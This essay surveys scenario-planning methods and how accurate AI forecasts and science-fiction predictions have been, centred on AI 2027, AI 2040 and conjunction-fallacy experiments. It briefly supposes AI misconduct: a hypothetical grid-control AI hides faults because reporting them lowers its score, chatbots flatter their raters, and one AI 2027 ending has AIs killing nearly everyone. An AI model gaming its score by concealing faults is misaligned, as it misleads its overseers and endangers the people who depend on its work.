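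The grid gives no evidence about which world will arrive. Its four boxes look equally likely because they are the same size, but nothing in the procedure makes them so, and the six forces could have produced fifteen pairs of axes. The grid is useful for exposing a plan that depends on one box, provided the planners are prepared to change the plan. Kleiner describes in strategy+business how he helped an internet provider write four futures during the dot-com boom. Three were optimistic, and in the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. He could not get his clients to take Gruel seriously, and the company no longer exists.

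Larger organisations have done similar things. In research that Chermack and colleagues summarise, Wade and others read the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies and found that many treated the work as a formality. At a 2006 retreat, managers at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that gave commercial spaceflight a large role and wrote new ones based on their old assumptions, though the rejected ideas later influenced the centre. These cases show how easily people can go through the steps of building scenarios without improving their judgement, but controlled experiments are a better way to find out whether scenarios improve judgement in general.

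### Layers, backcasting and games

Causal layered analysis, which the futurist Sohail Inayatullah set out in *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998), examines one issue at four depths. The top layer, the litany, consists of headlines, for example that AI will take a million jobs. Below it are social causes, such as wage costs and tax rules. The third layer is the worldview that frames the problem, here perhaps a belief that adults should get their income from an employer. The fourth is myth and metaphor. *Culture in the Code* (2026) connects today's arguments about AI to the Greek tales of Talos and Pandora, about artificial beings that serve their makers or turn on them. *Patterns of Patterns II* (2023) places the hope of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the whole range of human mental abilities, at this deepest level, and mentions "AI empowers workers" as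 an alternative myth. Participants then work back up, writing different scenarios from different layers. For a city short of parking, one scenario adds spaces, another has people work from home, and another questions the car. Inayatullah offers the method as a way to open up alternatives, not to predict, and it mostly reveals the participants' own beliefs.

Backcasting starts from a future that planners want and works back to the present. If the court service wanted every defendant to have a competent interpreter within an hour by 2040, it might reason that independent testers would need to approve a system in every language by 2037. The testers would need recordings of real hearings by 2033, so the courts would need legal permission to share them by 2030. The first job would therefore be to draft a law. Unlike the grid, which covers what might happen to the planners, backcasting identifies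 what they would have to do. It can reveal a necessary step that nobody has begun, but it doesn't estimate the probability of reaching the goal.

A tabletop exercise divides the story among several players. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people that the group, which made *AI 2027*, has run more than 30 times. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers consider this the last moment they can predict with any confidence. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. Because someone plays China, the game includes Chinese responses to American moves that a lone author might overlook. How often each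 event occurs is much weaker evidence, since it reflects how these players behave from this opening. The games also can't be used to estimate how likely the theft is, because they all assume it.

### How three AI projects worked

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending, then scrapped the result and did it all again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people informed the text. In a podcast interview (AXRP episode 50, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland dates the first draft to early 2024 and credits much of the project's success to the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

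Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They wrote out several hypotheses about the AIs' goals and used the most likely one, which he recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But choosing the most likely event every time leaves out surprises. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that none happens. A three-year story built from those guesses would contain no wild events, even though the chance of three years without one is only about 33%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises.

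The team's numerical forecasts shaped the story to different degrees. The forecast of computing power was used almost directly. The forecasts of when AI would automate research, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so they mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. The story's dates matched the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when the work began. By publication his median had moved later, though the team still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The year in the title is therefore not the output of a model.

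The authors first wrote an ending in which companies keep racing and AIs kill nearly everyone. They then added one in which the leading company slows down and humans stay in control. According to Lifland, they also tried to write a hopeful ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find a series of political events leading to it that seemed realistic to them. Uckelman expects writers of fiction to make this kind of discovery. It is good evidence about where the authors' picture of world politics rules out such an ending, but weaker evidence that the ending is actually unrealistic.

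The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose the factors that would define its AI scenarios before writing any plots. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its researchers listed 25 factors that could alter major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were fairly independent. These included whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes or a no gives 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds.

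The researchers then discarded worlds that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They assumed, for example, that the American and Chinese governments would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI was already accelerating research, and that rule alone removed a quarter of the 512. They also left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, although they didn't think such worlds unlikely. The share of published futures that include misuse is therefore not an estimate of how likely misuse is.

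They grouped what remained into ten narratives, drafted them year by year and sent them to a panel of 20 experts, whose comments changed the plots. For example, the arms race originally led to open conflict, and the researchers added a second ending with a long standoff. The group published the results as Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which has five main scenarios. The panel included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the researchers took some of the upper limits on computing power in their scenarios from *AI 2027*, so agreement between the two projects is only partly independent.

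The AI Futures Project spent about a year on the third project, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), and announced it on 9 July as an account of what should happen, not what will. In Plan A, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and companies make their AI research public. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* recommends that the governments adopt the plan, and predicts what would follow, including that only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

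Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that something like the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. The exact sequence of events in the story is far less likely. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*.

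### Why write a story?

The AI Futures Project wrote a story rather than a table of events with dates and probabilities mainly because a story's writer has to say what happens next. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a detailed, plausible world in which a policy succeeds, and seeing where the attempt fails. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the US would do with its year in the lead if it beat China to AGI: hack Chinese laboratories, sell China a licence, or do nothing. A scenario writer has to answer that question, which the slogan of beating China leaves open.

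While drafting *AI 2040*, the group found a gap of this kind in its own plan. In the draft, the US and China agreed to pause AI development, but neither could check whether the other was complying because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed its real policy priorities. With a table of probabilities for "pause agreed" and "verification technology ready", the group might not have noticed that the first depended on the second.

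Lifland adds that a story gives critics something definite to dispute, and that readers find it more pressing than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it. These effects on readers help with persuasion more than accuracy, since Alexander's rewriting added urgency but no evidence.

The group acknowledges several drawbacks. Like Yudkowsky's novelist, a scenario writer has to pick one outcome at each step, so the story can't easily show which parts the writer is sure of. People also tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, and this affects writers as well as readers. The AI Futures Project added footnotes, supplements and a panel of forecasts beside the text of *AI 2027* to restore some of the missing numbers. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each future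 seriously instead of asking which was most likely.

### Exploring, predicting and recommending

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Aalto University calls these types predictive, explorative and normative, and treats them as rough guides. *AI 2027* is mainly predictive, since its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". The Centre for Future Generations' work is explorative, and Plan A is a recommendation that includes predictions.

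Readers can already check the first years of *AI 2027* against events, but a fair test has to account for how confident its authors were in each prediction. If they gave the AIs' goals in the story a 10–20% chance, they expected to be wrong about those goals, so a miss there would be only weak evidence against the forecast, while a miss on something they thought nearly certain would count heavily against it.

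Exploration needs a different test, because a set of futures without probabilities doesn't predict which one will happen. Checking whether the set included something like what happened is too easy, since the 512 combinations cover every possible arrangement of the nine factors. The researchers risked being wrong only when they discarded combinations as implausible. If governments entered a full-scale race without AI that accelerates research, that would show the researchers had discarded too much. Otherwise, the test is whether the scenarios helped someone make a better plan, as the court service might by keeping some of its interpreters.

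A recommendation is not wrong just because nobody follows it. It should be judged by whether it would have the results claimed for it and whether it would do better than the alternatives, which is why *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other plans. Its predictions about Plan A apply only if the plan is adopted. By the report's own figures, there is at least an 80% chance that nobody will ever be able to check those predictions directly, so readers have to examine the reasoning instead. One commenter on the announcement objected that *AI 2040* ignored a politically tempting alternative, in which the US government takes over the AI companies. This objection would be strong even if Plan A were an excellent idea, because *AI 2040* also claims that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

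The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* endorses much of the advice but describes the narrative as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. He expects that, as science fiction usually does, it makes the future easier for humans to understand than the real one will be.

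## How accurate stories about the future have been

People who claim that science fiction predicted something usually start with an invention and look for a story that contains it. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits Arthur C. Clarke with the iPad, Isaac Asimov with online education, Douglas Adams with ebooks and Ray Bradbury with predicting that we would reach Mars, though only robots have reached it so far. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and the researchers who later scored his nonfiction counted that as correct too. Anyone who credits both predictions could have reported a success whether or not people had reached Mars.

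Even with strict judges, luck would produce some impressive matches. Suppose 200 novelists each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the next fifty years by tossing a coin. There is about an 88% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. An article about that novelist would make her seem able to predict the future, and nobody would write about the others. Asimov did talk about one of his own failed predictions, in an anecdote repeated by the magazine Big Issue. His short story "Everest" predicted that nobody would climb the mountain, but it came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit.

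### Three novelists as forecasters

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes an attempt to avoid this kind of selection. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are bad at predicting the future, and the economist Tyler Cowen had asked for a test that didn't just pick thinkers famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky vaguely remembered that people talk about the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. He googled the phrase, got Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions.

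Arb's team spent about eight weeks on the job. They collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted the predictions with a text search and by hand. Contractors helped to mark each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The team also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Most predictions had no clear date, so the team generally assumed the author's average horizon. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

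| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

The hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases. If those counted as misses, the rates would fall to 35%, 40% and 28%.

Asimov correctly predicted that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke thought in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, but elsewhere he wrote that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the cold.

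Whether 44% is good depends on how likely the predictions seemed when Asimov made them. If well-informed readers in 1964 would have given each one a 10% chance, he did extremely well, but if they would have said 60%, he did badly. Nobody recorded those probabilities, so the difficulty ratings stand in for them. But the raters already knew how things had turned out, and hindsight can distort their judgment in either direction. They can easily underrate an idea that has become ordinary, or read a vague one as a description of something that now exists. Leech, who led the scoring, recalls often smirking at a claim and then realising that it was true under a different name.

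*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky reaches a similar view, partly because professional futurists have done no better. A 2002 assessment judged accurate about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were about half true and half false, but among his predictions about 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

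A scorer who counts every miss can still bias the result by choosing whom to score. Luu, a programmer who ran a separate evaluation of futurists, wanted some successful forecasters for comparison and picked, from memory, people with decent records. Luu warns that this may introduce biases. Choosing forecasters this way is sensible for studying which techniques work, but it can't show how often futurists are right.

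Arb took no predictions from stories. Its figures measure how well three novelists forecast when they were trying to, so a reader can't apply a 44% hit rate to the plot of *I, Robot*. The figures do help a reader judge how reliable an author is before trusting a factual claim in a novel. On this record, Heinlein's bolder claims about the future deserve very little trust.

### Scoring the novels themselves

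James Yu's *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026) ranks works of fiction by how closely they resemble what happened. Yu listed 15 features of real AI, covering how developers built it, what it can do, and how people use it. Each story got a mark from 0 to 5 on each feature, and Yu combined the marks into a score out of 100. The top five were Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (65), Ken Liu's story "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (62), Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* and Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (61 each), and William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (60).

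Some of the resemblances are striking. In Chiang's novella, two employees spend years teaching digital creatures that their company sells as companions. The company collapses, the creatures' virtual world becomes obsolete, and moving them to a new one costs more than their owners can easily raise. In Heinlein's 1966 novel, a computer called Mike wants to understand humour. A friend offers to sort jokes from Mike's file of more than eleven thousand into categories such as "funny once" and "funny forever", so that Mike can work out the rule from examples. A second person grades the same jokes, and when the two disagree, Mike tends to side with her. Developers now train chatbots on human ratings, and the chatbots tend to flatter their raters.

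Heinlein came last of the three in Arb's scoring, but his novel is fourth on Yu's list. Arb counted Heinlein's wrong predictions against him, whereas Yu marked stories on features of real AI, with zero as the lowest mark, so a story loses nothing for containing things that never happened. Heinlein's Mike, for example, wakes up suddenly when he has more "neuristors" than a human brain has neurons, and then helps to run a revolution on the Moon. Yu's marks are one reader's judgement of resemblance. Yu chose well-known works and marked them alone, already knowing how AI had turned out. This method suits Yu's purpose, since Yu agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts.

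All five top-ranked stories scored zero for AI that makes research discoveries. Yu found no work from before 2017 that clearly describes the attention mechanism, the central component of the transformer design behind today's language models. None foresaw that a popular chatbot would come first and that agents able to find new mathematical results would follow within a few years. These omissions fit Yudkowsky's worry that storytellers leave out much of what could happen, although a search through famous works could have missed an obscure story that got these things right.

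### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo's first long scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), is a better test than a novel because he meant it to be realistic and divided it into years. He observes that authors usually begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events follow from earlier ones and aren't designed to entertain. So he started from the present and wrote what he thought was a plausible continuation for each year from 2022 to 2026. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

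*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded everything in the first three years that its author could reasonably state as a prediction:

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of Kokotajlo's 35 predictions, 19 were fully correct. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% and then 44%, as expected when each year builds on guesses about the last. On Arb's correctness scale from 0 to 2, the evaluator reports an average of 1.43 for Kokotajlo (the counts above imply 1.34) and 0.82 for Asimov, but calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking an average of 36 years ahead.

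The evaluator spent roughly an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. One of the predictions for 2022 was "The hype is building", which someone following AI closely would probably have marked correct in any year. Deciding what counts as a prediction was also difficult. When the evaluator asked a language model to extract predictions from the same text, the model found two valid ones that the evaluator had missed, but it also merged some predictions and missed others.

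*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, goes through the essay with Kokotajlo. He had written that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer in "bureaucracies", where several AIs pass work to one another. That is a fair description of today's agents. He had expected AI companies to earn back their training costs by about 2023, and the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. Kokotajlo says he simply asked what the obvious next step was at each point, and that he was lucky to get so many exact years right.

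Kokotajlo expected chip factories to be built faster than they were. He also expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research. His largest error was about politics. In the essay, AI propaganda and censorship become so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but also that propaganda might be having exactly as large an effect as he had predicted without anybody realising it. That prediction can't clearly fail if nobody can measure the effect.

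The essay is also a selected example, since readers returned to it in 2025 and 2026 partly because it had held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* introduces Kokotajlo by saying he "got it all right" before listing exceptions. Any 2021 vignette in which progress stalled has had far fewer readers since. The 19 correct answers are still much better than most people would have managed, but a fair estimate of how accurate such essays are would need to include the forgotten ones.

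### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* avoids much of that problem because it was famous before anyone could check it. It also included dated numerical predictions and a promise to grade them. Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first results in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluding that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the speed in the story. A later note on the same page raised the figure to about 75% as of July.

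These percentages come from a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story, 2 means that it is moving twice as fast, and 0.5 half as fast. For an event with a date, the simplest way to calculate it is:

pace = (time the event took in the story) ÷ (time it took in reality)

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in early April 2025. In the story, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so on this measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted. If everything moved at 65% of the predicted pace, an event set two years after publication would happen after about 37 months, or after 32 months at 75%.

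Small delays change a multiplier much more early in a forecast period. A company that is a month late on a two-month forecast gets 0.67, but a month's delay on a two-year forecast gives 0.96. The early grades are therefore noisy, and the valuation result in particular shouldn't carry much weight.

The coding forecast in AI 2027 was a clearer miss. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was about 72% at the time of writing. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, an increase of less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by its recent sales, reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it most likely that no company had done a substantially larger training run than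 the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

One forecast in *AI 2027* was either a hit or a miss, depending on which version of the predicted trend progress is compared with. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the coding tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the *AI 2027* forecasting model that leads to the scenario's events. But the graph originally published in April 2025 contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted. A reader who relied on it would be right to call the forecast a miss.

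Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave an overall figure of 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. They were grading their own story, so choosing the less flattering method counts in their favour.

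They also graded the prose, and judged most of it on pace. In the story, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito, but the agents struggle to find many users. In July 2025 OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and it did struggle to find users. Other passages were easier to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. The agents in the story are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which is a safe thing to say about almost any new software. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true. The story's most specific qualitative claims did less well. For example, its leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was zero to two months.

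### Changing the scorecard

In August the AI Futures Project graded the story again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Reality may have caught up somewhat, but the group had also dropped the oldest predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, which removed the bad miss on coding from the grade. It is reasonable to stop grading predictions whose deadlines have passed, but this means the 65% and 70–90% figures are not directly comparable.

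The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. A survey the authors had chosen in advance showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter trusted the survey more, because the authors' impressions come disproportionately from people interested in AI. The authors conceded that outsiders should also trust the survey more if they had nothing else to go on. They also suggested that public awareness perhaps didn't belong in the calculation, since models don't improve faster when more people hear about them.

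That argument is good for forecasting dates, but it would be a mistake to apply it when judging the story, because the story includes politics as well as technology, and public reaction affects whether a government would intervene. The same goes for the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, in which the Chinese government combines its AI projects and pours resources into them. The authors say this seems not to have happened. By contrast, they considered the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate.

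Outside assessments of *AI 2027* have mostly been favorable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of events and found that nearly all of them had expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though his figure for its overall pace, 70–90%, comes from its authors. He also describes a forecast in the story that had been accurate but became too low. The story has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

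### Compared with an ordinary survey

A scenario might do well simply because the next year was easy to predict. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported how 421 people did when the website AI Digest asked them for plain numerical forecasts about the end of 2025. The respondents came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. These are some of the median forecasts:

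| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

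The survey respondents and the story both overestimated programming scores and public concern. The story's revenue forecast was much better, at about 10% too low for OpenAI, while the survey's was nearly half too low for the three companies together. The story's writers had a few more months of data, and the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI thinks a correct figure would have closed only part of the gap. Over one year, a detailed story by a small team was about as accurate as the median of several hundred forecasts. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the AI Futures Project helped write up the survey.

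Nearly all of these exercises were more accurate about technology than about society. Arb found that each of the three novelists did better on what technology could do than on his predictions as a whole. Asimov's hit rate was 73% on technology and 44% overall. The evaluator of the 2021 essay thought its technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society, and *AI 2027* has so far been least accurate on public opinion and Chinese politics. One likely reason is that technical progress often follows measurable trends that a forecaster can extend, while there is much less data on how a society will react. Revenue is an exception, because it is easy to measure but most forecasters still failed to predict how fast it would grow.

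Another Epoch AI result matters more for the later chapters of *AI 2027*. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 than those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. People who agree closely about next year's scores can therefore disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to. Suppose a person who expects AI to take over AI research by 2028 would have given a 40% chance to revenue near $18 billion, and a person who doesn't would have given 30%. The successful forecast then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise a reader's probability for the 2028 claim from 20% to only 25%.

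### The autumn update

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecasts have changed considerably while they graded earlier predictions. They track a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. In August it was November 2027, with a 10–90% range of January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland, who had graded the same predictions, had a median of January 2030, more than two years later, and a range extending to 2070.

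On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI's contribution to speeding up research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February and August that contribution had been behind schedule, partly because Lifland and colleagues had lowered their estimate of it for early 2025. Much of this three-month change probably came from better measurement as well as events, so nobody could have graded this part of the story reliably at the time.

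All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year an AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually every mental task. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's estimate is about automating AI research, which many people with longer timelines accept could happen soon. They think progress in other fields would then have to wait for data collected in the real world. For them, news that AI research is speeding up is almost no evidence on the question they dispute (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

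"AI 2027" will be easy to check because 2027 is nearly here. But it assumes that no one substantially and deliberately slows AI development, so if a company or government does, Kokotajlo and colleagues could argue that their forecast was never tested. Films that warn of disasters are hard to test for the same reason. The forecasters have offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and if sceptics include the same kind of dates and numbers in theirs, readers will be able to compare the predictions when 2027 is over.

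## Experiments on what stories do to judgement and attitudes

Readers of *AI 2027* have to decide how much of it to believe long before anyone can finish checking its predictions. Psychologists have studied that kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly with very short stories about elections, floods and diplomatic crises. Political scientists have tested whether films change people's opinions about weapons and rebellion. These experiments bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a film can influence people who know it is fiction.

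### A story in five steps

By the conjunction rule, a story can't be more probable than any one of its events. To work out how probable the whole story is, a reader can multiply the probabilities of its steps, as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose a scenario describes how an AI system comes to run a country's power stations, and a reader gives each step a probability:

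| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 the grid operator lets an AI system run the power stations without human approval | 40% | 40% |
| The system learns to hide small faults, because reporting them lowers its score | 30% | 12% |
| Engineers find out, but managers keep it running to avoid the cost of replacing it | 50% | 6% |
| A hidden fault causes a week-long blackout | 20% | 1.2% |
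| The government bans AI from the grid | 70% | 0.84% |

By the reader's estimates, the whole story has about a 1 in 120 chance of happening, although each step has at least a 1 in 5 chance. A long story can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Twenty steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only a 12% chance of all happening.

An improbable story can still have a fairly probable ending. The government might ban AI from the grid after a hacking scandal or an election, without any blackout, and the reader could sensibly put the chance of a ban by any route at 15%. Someone who dismisses a ban because this story is unlikely is overlooking the other routes to it.

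It is also easy to multiply the wrong numbers. The last row needs the chance of a ban after a week without electricity, which the reader put at 70%. If she used the 15% chance of a ban in general, her estimate for the story would be almost five times lower than what she believes. A critic who multiplies a long list of doubtful steps can make this mistake without noticing, because it takes effort to imagine that all the earlier steps have already happened.

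### What a plausible cause does to an estimate

People who judge by feel often break the rule, including people who forecast for a living. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a test with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (The averages are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

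Adding a cause also raised the estimated chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question mentioned a dramatic rise in prices. In a similar test with 245 students in British Columbia, the average estimate for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people was 2.2%, rising to 3.1% when the question said an earthquake in California caused the flood.

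Misreading the question might explain the answers to Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, but it can't explain the forecasts in Istanbul. The problem describes Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most people rank "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". They may take "bank teller" to mean a teller who isn't a feminist. In Istanbul, as *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out, each group saw only one version, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

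Tversky and Kahneman also tried a bet that didn't mention probability. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was the same as another with a green added at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. The longer sequence had a more typical mix of colours, though, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it.

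The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors can be "made to disappear" if the questions ask about frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's programme, but less for his wish to overturn the original findings. Whoever is right about human nature, someone reading a scenario can use the suggestion by imagining 1,000 countries like the one in the blackout story. In 400 of them the AI runs the power stations, in 120 it also hides faults, in 60 the managers also keep it, in 12 there is also a blackout, and in about 8 a ban follows. Counting this way makes it hard to conclude that blackouts with a particular cause are more common than blackouts overall.

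People can judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, and much of this error seems to come from a causal link between the two. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr. F., a man selected by chance for a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question made a second, unrelated man the one over 55, because his age doesn't help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

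In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation. It seemed less likely to them that the suspect had killed an employee than that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive generally has this effect when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely on its own, and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. Competent scenario writers look for such causes, like the score that penalises honest fault reports in the blackout story.

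The Istanbul averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might reasonably raise her estimate when reminded of it. If so, the people who saw only the suspension gave too low a figure because they had overlooked one way it could happen. Neither event happened in 1983, but both averages were close to zero, so the outcome barely favours one over the other (the likelihood ratio is about 1.003).

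### Imagining an outcome

A story may not need a good explanation to affect its readers. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some of the students to explain the result they imagined made no further difference.

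Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come to mind easily.

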